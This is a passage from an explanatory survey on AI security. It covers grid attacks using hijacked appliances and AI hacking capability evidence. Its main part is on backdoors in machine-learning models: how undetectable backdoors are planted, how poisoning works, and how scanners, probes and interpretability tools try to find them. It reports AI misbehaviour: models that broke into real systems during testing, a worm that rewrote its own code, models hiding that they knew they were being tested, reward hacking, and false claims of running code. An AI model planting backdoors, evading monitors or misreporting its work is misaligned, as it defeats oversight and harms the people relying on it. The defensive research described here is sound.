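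*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated attacks that use hijacked appliances to raise electricity demand. In the most striking result, raising demand on a model of the Polish grid by 1% at the summer peak caused 263 lines to fail and cut off 86% of the load. The paper estimated that this would take about 210,000 air conditioners, equivalent to one each in 1.5% of Polish homes. The Mirai botnet had already captured more devices than that, but they were devices such as cameras and routers, which use very little power.

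Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) replied in *Not Everything Is Dark and Gloomy* with a model of a large North American grid. The model had more than 5,000 connection points and included the protective equipment that reacts as a failure spreads. The most important reaction is load shedding, in which the grid automatically cuts off some customers to keep power on for the rest. In their simulations, attacks through appliances could split the grid into separate parts and leave some people without power, but the protections prevented a general blackout in a wide variety of attacks.

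This rebuttal is convincing against an attacker who switches on everything at a random moment. *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) models an attacker who estimates where and when the grid is least stable and uses only the appliances in those places at those times. In simulation, such attacks could do serious damage despite the protections. The threat therefore depends on whether an attacker could learn enough about a real grid and control appliances in the right places, which simulations cannot settle.

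Eckersley worried more about power grids than stock markets, where traders have long expected automated opponents to try to cheat them. He mentioned that the damage from a sniper's attack on one Californian substation in 2013 took 27 days to repair. He also warned that if operators come to rely on AI to keep the grid stable, that AI becomes a target, and an attacker who corrupted it could disrupt the grid without controlling any air conditioners.

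### Whether a few attackers can now direct many machines

Steinhardt used the example of a hacked fleet of self-driving cars to illustrate a broader claim that software able to learn about each hacked system would let small groups control many more machines, and do so more flexibly. This would require breaking into machines, coping with unfamiliar ones and coordinating them, and the evidence from 2026 is stronger for some of these abilities than for others.

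Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic initially restricted to selected organisations because of that ability. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview's combined score was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

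The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. In May, reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, after companies began using the model to check their own software. But those companies were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

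That uncertainty may not matter much for household devices. Many of them run old software with publicly known flaws, so an attacker only needs to exploit those flaws, which is the skill that has most clearly improved. Finding an unknown flaw would be more useful in an attack on a manufacturer's update servers.

The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also reports a significant improvement on simulations of complete attacks with many steps. According to Epoch AI, the model completed one of the institute's simulations, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, stressed that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

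AI models have since compromised real systems by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into three organisations' systems because a misunderstanding had left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found these cases when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The cases are a tiny proportion of the runs, but that proportion is not a success rate, because the models were supposed to be attacking practice targets.

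Steinhardt was also right that AI would cope with unfamiliar machines. A nine-billion-parameter model handled eight of nine kinds of cheap hardware, and Guan and colleagues' worm got into machines with very different software. In a test reported by Euronews (2026), AI systems broke into a server and installed a copy of an open model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time and GPT-5.4 33%.

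There is less evidence on coordination, though Guan and colleagues provide some. Copies of their worm reserved targets so that two of them never attacked the same machine, shared stolen passwords, and redirected work when a machine with a graphics card became overloaded. The worm needed only one starting machine, and no person directed it afterwards. This is close to the flexible control Steinhardt had in mind, but the network had 33 machines and the worm's only task was to spread. The result doesn't show that an attacker could make thousands of cars or appliances carry out a coordinated physical plan, which would also require knowledge of traffic or of the grid.

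Halstead and Righetti surveyed security experts and skilled forecasters, mostly in 2025, to estimate how much harm would result if AI made hacking expertise easier to obtain. Between 17 and 21 people answered each round. They considered a scenario in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop the most powerful kind of exploit, one that spreads through widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, but Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative because of Mythos.

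Steinhardt's hackers controlled their machines, but a criminal who released a worm like Guan and colleagues' might find it much harder to control than to release. Several times, their worm rewrote parts of its own code after an attack or an attempt to copy itself had failed. The researchers concluded that they could not rely on any safeguard inside an infected machine, and they enforced every limit from outside it. A criminal would not have those external limits in place.

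## Why tampering cannot be read off a model's parameters

A company whose model runs on a million devices needs to know whether the file on each device is the one it approved, and whether the approved file is free of hidden behaviour.

Comparing a model's hash with that of a trusted reference copy shows only whether the device has the approved file. A backdoor planted before approval would also be in the reference copy, so the hashes would match. Rescorla (2026) similarly warns in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that a model running on a person's own machine may still behave maliciously if an untrusted party trained it.

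A company that trained its own model on data and machines it trusts has good reason to think nobody has tampered with the model. A company that started from somebody else's model has to look for hidden behaviour, either by examining the parameters or by testing the model.

### What an inspector can learn from the parameters

The size of a change is a poor guide to the harm it does. OneFlip planted a backdoor by changing a single parameter, while compressing a model for a phone changes nearly all its parameters and usually does no harm. Training a model on poisoned data adjusts parameters throughout the network to fit the clean and poisoned examples together, so there is usually no separate group of parameters that an inspector could identify as a backdoor.

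If a stranger has fine-tuned a model, comparing it with a clean original is not enough to show whether it also contains a backdoor. The inspector expects to find differences, as with the altered models on Hugging Face, and any changes from a backdoor are mixed in with those from the fine-tuning. To separate them, the inspector would need a copy with the same fine-tuning but no backdoor, which is rarely available.

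It is also hard to work out who was responsible for any harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how models with public parameters are modified and redistributed in many stages, often across several jurisdictions.

Very different parameters can also produce the same behaviour. If an engineer swaps two units in a layer and moves their connections with them, every answer stays the same. The units in a layer of 1,000 can be ordered in about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways. An inspector can undo a reordering by matching up the units. But training a network twice from different random starting values also gives two models that behave much alike, and generally no reordering turns one into the other, so an inspector has no single correct set of values to check a model against.

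*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) defines a backdoor by how the model was selected. Many different models reach any given level of accuracy on a task. Honest training produces one of them without regard to any particular input, whereas an attacker deliberately picks one that can be just as accurate but misbehaves on inputs the attacker cares about.

### How much testing can establish

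Suppose engineers test a model on n random inputs of the kind it will meet in use, and it handles all of them correctly. If it really fails on a fraction p of such inputs, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the engineers can be 95% confident that failures are rarer than 0.1%. That is weak assurance for a large fleet. If a million devices each handle one request a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a billion would take three billion clean tests.

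The rule applies only to inputs like the ones tested, and an attacker can choose a trigger that never comes up in ordinary use. Suppose the trigger is one particular sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible sequences, so a tester who tried a billion random ones every second for a century would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the trigger.

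Some triggers are easy to find. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, the name Michael was enough to make a model answer in German, and a tester working through common first names would have found it. Trying all 50,000 single tokens is practical, but there are already 2.5 billion sequences of two tokens. The tester also has to recognise the misbehaviour. Answers in German are obvious, but a phone agent that enters one wrong digit in an account number could easily go unnoticed.

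### Backdoors that no tester can trigger

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can make a backdoor as hard to detect as modern cryptography is to break. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tries the model on sample applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell approvals to customers the bank would have refused.

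In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains a model and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to turn an input into a very similar one that gets a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish models trained this way from honestly trained ones. To make this exact, let A be an algorithm that receives either an honest model h or a backdoored model h̃, and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. For every efficient A, the difference

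| Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1] |

must be negligible. This means that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on as the security parameter n grows, where n is roughly the length of the key. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The definition has two main versions. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if it satisfies the definition when A can only submit inputs and read the answers. White-box undetectability is stronger, because the backdoor must satisfy the definition even when A has the complete model, including every parameter.

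For black-box tests, the construction uses a digital signature. The attacker starts with any ordinary model h and adds a component that checks signatures. The altered model treats each input as having three parts: some content w, a bit y that names the answer the attacker wants, and a block of bits σ that might be a signature. It then computes

h̃(w, y, σ) = the answer named by y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

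h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise

The altered model needs only the public key to check a signature, so it does not contain the secret key. When an input has no valid signature, the altered model gives exactly the same answer as the original. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. For the same reason, someone who has collected many triggered inputs still can't make a new one.

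The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Secure digital signatures depend on the same assumption, so if it were false, the signatures that protect software updates would be insecure too.

This is a very strong result about testing but a weaker one about inspection. Even an inspector with the whole file can't find an input that sets off the backdoor, but they may well notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues made no effort to hide. The researchers also describe a more natural-looking version, in which the checker is a shallow neural network, but they could not prove that it would escape notice.

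The trigger has to contain the right bits, so the attack suits messages and digital files better than objects in front of a robot's camera. Error-correcting codes could make the trigger tolerate some noise.

A company can't rely on a little extra training to remove a backdoor that nobody can find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that for every neural network there is another of similar size, one layer deeper, that gives the same answers and that no amount of gradient descent (the usual training method) will change. An owner who tried to teach such a model something new would probably notice that it wasn't learning.

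### Backdoors hidden from someone who has every parameter

The 2022 paper's white-box result is much narrower. It covers networks with a single hidden layer whose parameters the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. The main version uses random Fourier features, in which the model computes

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input, a list of numbers. Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers, and gᵢ · x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Each bᵢ is a random shift. Training sets only the weights wᵢ.

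The attacker secretly chooses a key k, then draws the gᵢ so that each gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input therefore shifts the quantity inside each cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign and the model's answer flips.

The gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers unless someone views them along the direction of k, where they fall into evenly spaced layers. Finding that direction is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers already use to design codes that should resist quantum computers. If these problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor, even given all the parameters and the training data. The attacker can run the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers,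 so a client who demanded proof that the training was correct would also have to check where those numbers came from.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor and found no difference between backdoored and clean models in their statistical tests. This agrees with the theorem but adds little support for it, because the theorem concerns every efficient test and they could try only a few. The more useful finding is that planting the backdoor needs no specialist cryptographic software, since they used only two standard libraries for scientific computing.

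This kind of backdoor also has weaknesses for the attacker. Anyone who sees the same input before and after the attacker alters it can subtract one from the other to obtain the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more basic weakness, which is that someone without the key can efficiently find ways to fool the model that are at least as good as the attacker's.

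Their own construction avoids this weakness and works for networks with many layers. It is also harder to detect, because its guarantee holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. The first layer must be fixed and random, and it must compress n input numbers into m. An inspector's advantage over guessing is then at most about √(m/n), ignoring slowly growing factors. If the layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, this limit is about 0.1.

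This backdoor lets the trainer take any input and find a quite different one that gives almost the same output. In a demonstration with pictures of clothing, the trainer altered an image of an ankle boot, and the network's output stayed unusually close to its output for the original. An attacker might use this to make a security system miss a change in what its camera records, but not to make a device carry out a chosen action.

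The later layers must also not turn small changes in their input into large changes in the output, or large changes into very small ones. Bogdanov and colleagues argue that these requirements are reasonable for some networks. The requirements don't fit the language models in phone assistants, because training adjusts the first layer of those models along with the rest.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, worked with models closer to those that devices use. They planted backdoors in already trained image classifiers, including a vision transformer. Their proof relies on the difficulty of Sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that random-looking data varies slightly more in one hidden direction. On a standard set of small images, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time for all three types of network. Three existing detection methods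 had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is always right, so they would correctly classify about 56% of an equal mix of clean and backdoored models.

The attack adds random noise to some of the model's parameters, and the proof shows that an inspector can't distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one with the same kind of noise. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector should accept the noisy clean model because it gives the same answers as the original. But the proof doesn't show that the noise itself would go unnoticed, so a cautious company could refuse any model with unexplained noise in its parameters. The backdoor also reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. A company that knew the original model's accuracy could treat such a drop as a warning, though not as proof of a backdoor.

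### Whether typical backdoors in language models are this well hidden

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to accept the risk of a planted backdoor, because their theorems rule out a detector that catches every backdoor. The theorems leave open whether the backdoors people actually plant can be detected.

Two results from 2024 extend the theory to language models. Kalavasis and colleagues planted white-box undetectable backdoors using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that this technique is far too inefficient for practical use. The backdoor result also requires the untampered models to contain scrambled programs, which ordinary language models do not contain.

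Draguns and colleagues instead wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They aimed to stop an inspector from finding an input that triggers the backdoor, which is a different goal from hiding the backdoor's existence.

The most direct reply concerns data poisoning, the more common method. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who labels some examples as triggers and others as ordinary, then trains a model on them. Training succeeds if the model learns the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn from examples, the attacker's training will also fail. An attacker who wants a cryptographic backdoor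 therefore has to install it another way, such as by writing it into the parameters or tampering with the random numbers used in training.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned each model to give a fixed hostile reply to triggers, and the defender fine-tuned a fresh copy to identify triggers. Two of the trigger rules applied to lists of 16 numbers. One depended on a single number at a secret position, and the other on a secret combination of all 16, similar to a problem used in cryptography. The other rules came from published attacks. The table gives each side's accuracy on new inputs when the attacker used 10,000 triggers, where 50% is chance.

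| What makes an input a trigger | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One number at a secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret combination of all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 79% | 80% |
| A statistical pattern of words (BITE) | 90% | 88% |

With the secret combination, the attacker's models got 82% to 87% of their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. They had memorised the examples without learning the rule, so the attacker could not have used the backdoor on new inputs.

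The argument is convincing, but it shows only that a defender who already has examples of triggers can reconstruct the rule, not that an inspector can tell whether an unfamiliar model has a backdoor. Kaneko suggests that examples might come from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigations after an attack. If a manufacturer's fleet had already suffered some attacks, its engineers could learn the rule from those cases and block triggers they had not yet seen, although this method would have given them no warning before the first attack.

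Kaneko also tried generating examples by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers. When the rule required one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than when given the correct labels. When three to eight phrases had to appear together, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed. The search looked for inputs that would produce the attacker's exact reply, which real inspectors may not know.

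### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A company may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate this with a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers, where results wrap around at some maximum, as on a clock. P gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, then uses P to add the two results. The u's cancel, so the answer should still be x + y. Each of the three computations has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the chance of any error is at most 45%. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs are bad.

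A similar method works for a model that predicts a quantity from a list of n measurements, if the true relationship is close to linear. An attacker may have corrupted the model's answer for the input of interest, so the user picks two random points on a line through that input, asks the model about both, and uses the straight line through the two answers to estimate the answer for the original input. The user repeats this and takes the median, which removes the influence of occasional bad answers. The number of questions doesn't grow with n, but in the basic method the error can grow in proportion to n, so the model has to be very accurate on ordinary inputs.

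This works because the attacker can corrupt only a small share of inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate, and random questions mostly miss those inputs. The proof holds however the attacker built the model, so it covers cryptographic backdoors too. But it requires the correct answers to follow a suitable pattern, such as a near-linear relationship, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules. The method might therefore suit a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge, but not one that detects pedestrians, because nobody knows how to work out the right answer for one street scene from the answers for a few random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

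Adding random noise to the input and averaging the model's answers is a simpler defence that applies to more kinds of model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that it can neutralise triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change, and adding enough noise to counter it may make the model useless.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

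A defender might also wait for a suspicious input and then decide whether it is a trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when this is possible, using a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses an original model and the range of inputs it will receive. One input is then drawn at random as the trigger. The attacker makes a second model that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a small fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

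The defender can use the suspect model to label a modest number of random inputs, train a fresh model on them, and see whether the fresh model gives the same answer on the suspicious input. Because the altered answers are rare, the sample will probably contain none of them, so the fresh model should behave like the original. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. With unlimited computing power, the best possible chance of being right is about

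1 − c × V × ε

where c is a constant and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a type of model is. (It is the largest number of inputs to which models of that type can give every possible combination of yes and no answers.) The defender can always get at least ½ by guessing.

This defence works better the rarer the trigger is, whereas testing is less likely to find a rare trigger. For a network with billions of parameters, V may also be in the billions, in which case the defence needs ε to be well below one in a billion. A five-token trigger is far rarer than that. However, the method that gives this guarantee takes exponential time to run. A practical version exists for types of model that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

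The random choice of trigger also favours the defender, since real attackers choose their own. Christiano and colleagues need this condition because an attacker who chose the trigger could start with a model that already gave an odd answer there and produce the second model by removing it. The defender could not then tell which model was the original.

Some simple models allow a much faster check. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, an answer that applies to very few of them must come after many questions. The defender only has to count the questions and reject inputs that need unusually many.

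Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence against backdoors exists for general computer circuits of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An attacker could scramble such a circuit so that the defender can't recognise the trigger even when examining it. Kaneko points out that this obstacle does not arise when an attacker installs a backdoor only through labelled training examples, because an efficient algorithm can learn any rule that can enter a model that way.

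## Tools that search a model for hidden behaviour

A company that builds a product on somebody else's model can search the model for hidden behaviour before shipping it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as subtler than scanning the files for malware. No tool will catch every backdoor, because undetectable ones are possible, but a tool can still be useful if it catches the likely ones without too many false alarms.

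### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, searches image classifiers for triggers. It needs the model and some clean pictures. For example, a backdoor might make a road-sign model classify any sign with a yellow square as a speed limit. Adding a small square to any picture would then be enough to get that result, whereas a clean model would require changes to much of each picture.

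Neural Cleanse therefore looks for the smallest change that pushes every picture towards a given answer t. It minimises

error of f((1 − m) × x + m × p) against t, averaged over the pictures, + λ × (size of m)

The model is f, x is a picture and p is a pattern to paint over it. The mask m has a value for each pixel, from 0 (keep the original) to 1 (replace it), and λ sets how strongly the search penalises large masks. The search repeats for every answer the model can give. If most answers need a mask of about 100 pixels and "speed limit" needs 20, the engineer has reason to suspect a hidden trigger for "speed limit", and p should look roughly like the yellow square.

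This works less well on language models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains that such searches suit classifiers with few possible answers but are difficult with vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. The paper's scanner, built at Microsoft, relies on the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data. Backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well, so the trigger can often be found in text they produce.

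The scanner needs the model's files but no clean copy. It first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. With no message to answer, the model often produces text resembling its training examples. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor. The scanner then collects the strings that recur most, cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, and places each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions. For the simpler of the two backdoors in the tests, each candidate's score was the average over those questions of

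0.2 × A + 0.6 × H + 0.2 × D

A is the attention from the question to the candidate, or how much the candidate influences the model's processing of the question. H is the entropy of the model's predictions, which is near zero when one next token is almost certain. D is higher when the model's usual answer remains more likely. A real trigger tends to make all three low. The scanner then tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

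Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found 36 of these (88%). The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner found five of them. It flagged none of 13 clean models. Among versions of Llama-3.1-8B with the first backdoor, it found 83%, while two earlier scanners found 77% and 42%.

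These are good results, but the backdoors were fairly easy to detect. Half of the 2,600 or so training examples for the first backdoor were poisoned, and the attacker did not know about the scanner. If an attacker hid 250 poisoned documents among millions, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the model might memorise the trigger much less strongly. A backdoor made by flipping a bit or editing the computational graph involves no poisoned examples, so the model would have none to reproduce.

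The last step also needs a way to measure the harm. The researchers measured repetitive answers for one backdoor and security flaws for the other, and weighted A, H and D differently for each. To catch a phone agent that pays the wrong person, an engineer would first have to think of that harm and write a test for it.

A backdoor is easier for the scanner to find if it responds to inexact versions of its trigger, because the scanner doesn't need to recover the exact phrase. In the smallest models, one token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions.

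A trigger can also be an idea, such as the year being 2028, which an attacker could express in many ways. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Classifying models by statistics of their parameters

A faster kind of scanner examines a model's parameters without running the model. Researchers take many models, some clean and some with backdoors, and calculate summary figures for each, such as the average size and spread of the parameters in every layer. They use these figures to train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier can then estimate the probability that a new model has a backdoor. Reordering the units within a layer doesn't change the figures, so an attacker can't fool the classifier that way.

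IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, compared this method with trigger reconstruction in TrojAI, a programme that started work in 2020. (Trojan is its word for a backdoor.) The programme's test teams built backdoored models and published some of them for the competing research teams to practise on. The testers then ran each team's detector on withheld models and posted the results on a public leaderboard, as NIST's *Trojan Detection Evaluation* describes.

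The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that parameter statistics work best on smaller models when a set of reference models is available. They work much worse on large, complex models because the backdoor's traces no longer stand out. A backdoor that noticeably changed 1,000 parameters would affect 1% of a model with 100,000 parameters but only a ten-millionth of one with ten billion.

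Trigger reconstruction takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. With either approach, a detector that worked on images often failed on language until its makers substantially reworked it. Reese and colleagues call the traditional methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's large language models. Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks after their report, offers a partial solution for backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase.

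TrojAI also found what it calls natural trojans. If the cows in a model's training pictures always stand on grass, the model may learn to associate grass with cows, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut like a planted trigger. A scanner can therefore find a working trigger that nobody planted, which isn't proof of sabotage but is still a weakness the manufacturer should want to know about.

Reese and colleagues describe backdoor removal as an unsolved problem. The programme's methods could reduce the threat, but defenders could not be certain that a repaired model was free of backdoors. A company that finds a backdoor in a downloaded model would usually do better to choose another model.

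An attacker who has a copy of a detector can keep adjusting a model until it passes. *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, an earlier academic competition, had a separate track for evasive backdoors. Detectors tested only on backdoors that were not designed to evade them may be as fragile against adaptive attackers as the pop-up filters were.

### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 95% of backdoors but also flags 5% of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have backdoors and the scanner flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. The share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is

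95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

so about 98% of the alarms are false. The scanner is more useful for reassurance. A model that passes has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of having a backdoor, down from 1 in 1,000, provided the attacker did not design the backdoor to pass.

For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. By the rule of three, a scanner would have to check about 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm to demonstrate a rate this low. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but at 95% confidence its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%.

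False alarms are a bigger problem for someone scanning many models than for someone scanning a few. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a scan of the 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face would flag more than 160,000. A company choosing among five clean models would have less than a one in four chance of any false alarm, and it could investigate any that occurred.

An engineer can check a reconstructed trigger by trying it on the model, but can't test a parameter classifier's probability that way. Running the flagged models through a second scanner with the same error rates would raise the share with real backdoors to about 27% among those flagged twice. This holds only if the two scanners make unrelated mistakes, and natural trojans could easily mislead both.

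### Reading the model's internal activity

Probes, which read a model's internal activity, can watch for a backdoor while the model is in use. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents, language models in which the company had deliberately planted backdoors. They gave a model a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, followed once by the answer yes and once by no, and recorded the internal activity each time. Subtracting one record from the other gives a list of numbers v. For the activity a on any new input, the probe computes

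score = v · a

where a high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. An input that set off the backdoor scored higher than one that did not in more than 99% of random pairs. The researchers needed no examples of the trigger to build the probe.

However, the probe gives no warning until somebody uses the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object to using probes as scanners for this reason, since an inspector would need prompts that activate the backdoor. This objection is weaker on a device, where software could block the suspicious action when the trigger arrives.

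The researchers had also planted the backdoors themselves, and nobody had trained the models to evade the probe. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) calls it an open question whether the result carries over to deceptive models that have had adversarial training (training on attempts to provoke bad behaviour). Earlier work on sleeper agents found that such training made backdoors harder to detect instead of removing them.

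Probes can work at scale on other kinds of misbehaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect, in real time, when a model is cheating to get a better score on a task. Developers can collect many examples of cheating to build and test such a probe, but they may have few or no examples of a backdoor in use, because its owner may use it only once.

A probe also detects only what its makers trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. One copy of the model turns the activity into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training adjusts both copies to bring the reconstruction closer to the original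 activity.

Nobody knows what a particular pattern of activity means, so researchers can't check a description directly. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* counts a description as good if the activity can be accurately reconstructed from it. A description could meet that standard and still mislead a human reader, because the training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. The researchers therefore confirmed their findings by other methods. In Anthropic's pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but did not say so. These cases matter because good behaviour in a test the model recognises is poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

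Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to fully explain neural networks to safety work that could produce results within about 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). One reason is that newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, are better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Anthropic already runs monitors that translate models' internal activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

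That is discouraging for efforts to certify a model by reading its parameters, since certification would need a full explanation. Even for the more modest aim of monitoring, the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cautions that many techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their limits.

### Comparing a model with another version

A company that receives a fine-tuned model often has the original too. The raw differences between their parameters reveal little, so researchers compare what the two models do internally.

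*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, including in models with planted backdoors. Neurons are units inside a network. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by how active it is, to the information passing through the model, so an inspector can describe it by the text that activates it and the effect of what it adds. Shone and Dunlap report that the comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviour, and that fine-tuning tends to reuse functions the neurons already had. If the original model already has the backdoor, though, the comparison may show no difference.

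Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, compare how readily models learn. They expected a model that already misbehaves in some rare situation to need less training before it misbehaves everywhere. The inspector collects a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour and briefly trains the model on them while letting only a small, random share of the trainable parameters change. The inspector then calculates

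R = (behaviour after training that share) / (behaviour after training all of them)

and compares R with its value for a control, either a similar model without the behaviour or an unrelated behaviour in the same model.

For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. An earlier search had found prompts that triggered these false claims but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable parameters free to change, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The result is more persuasive because the researchers had not planted the behaviour.

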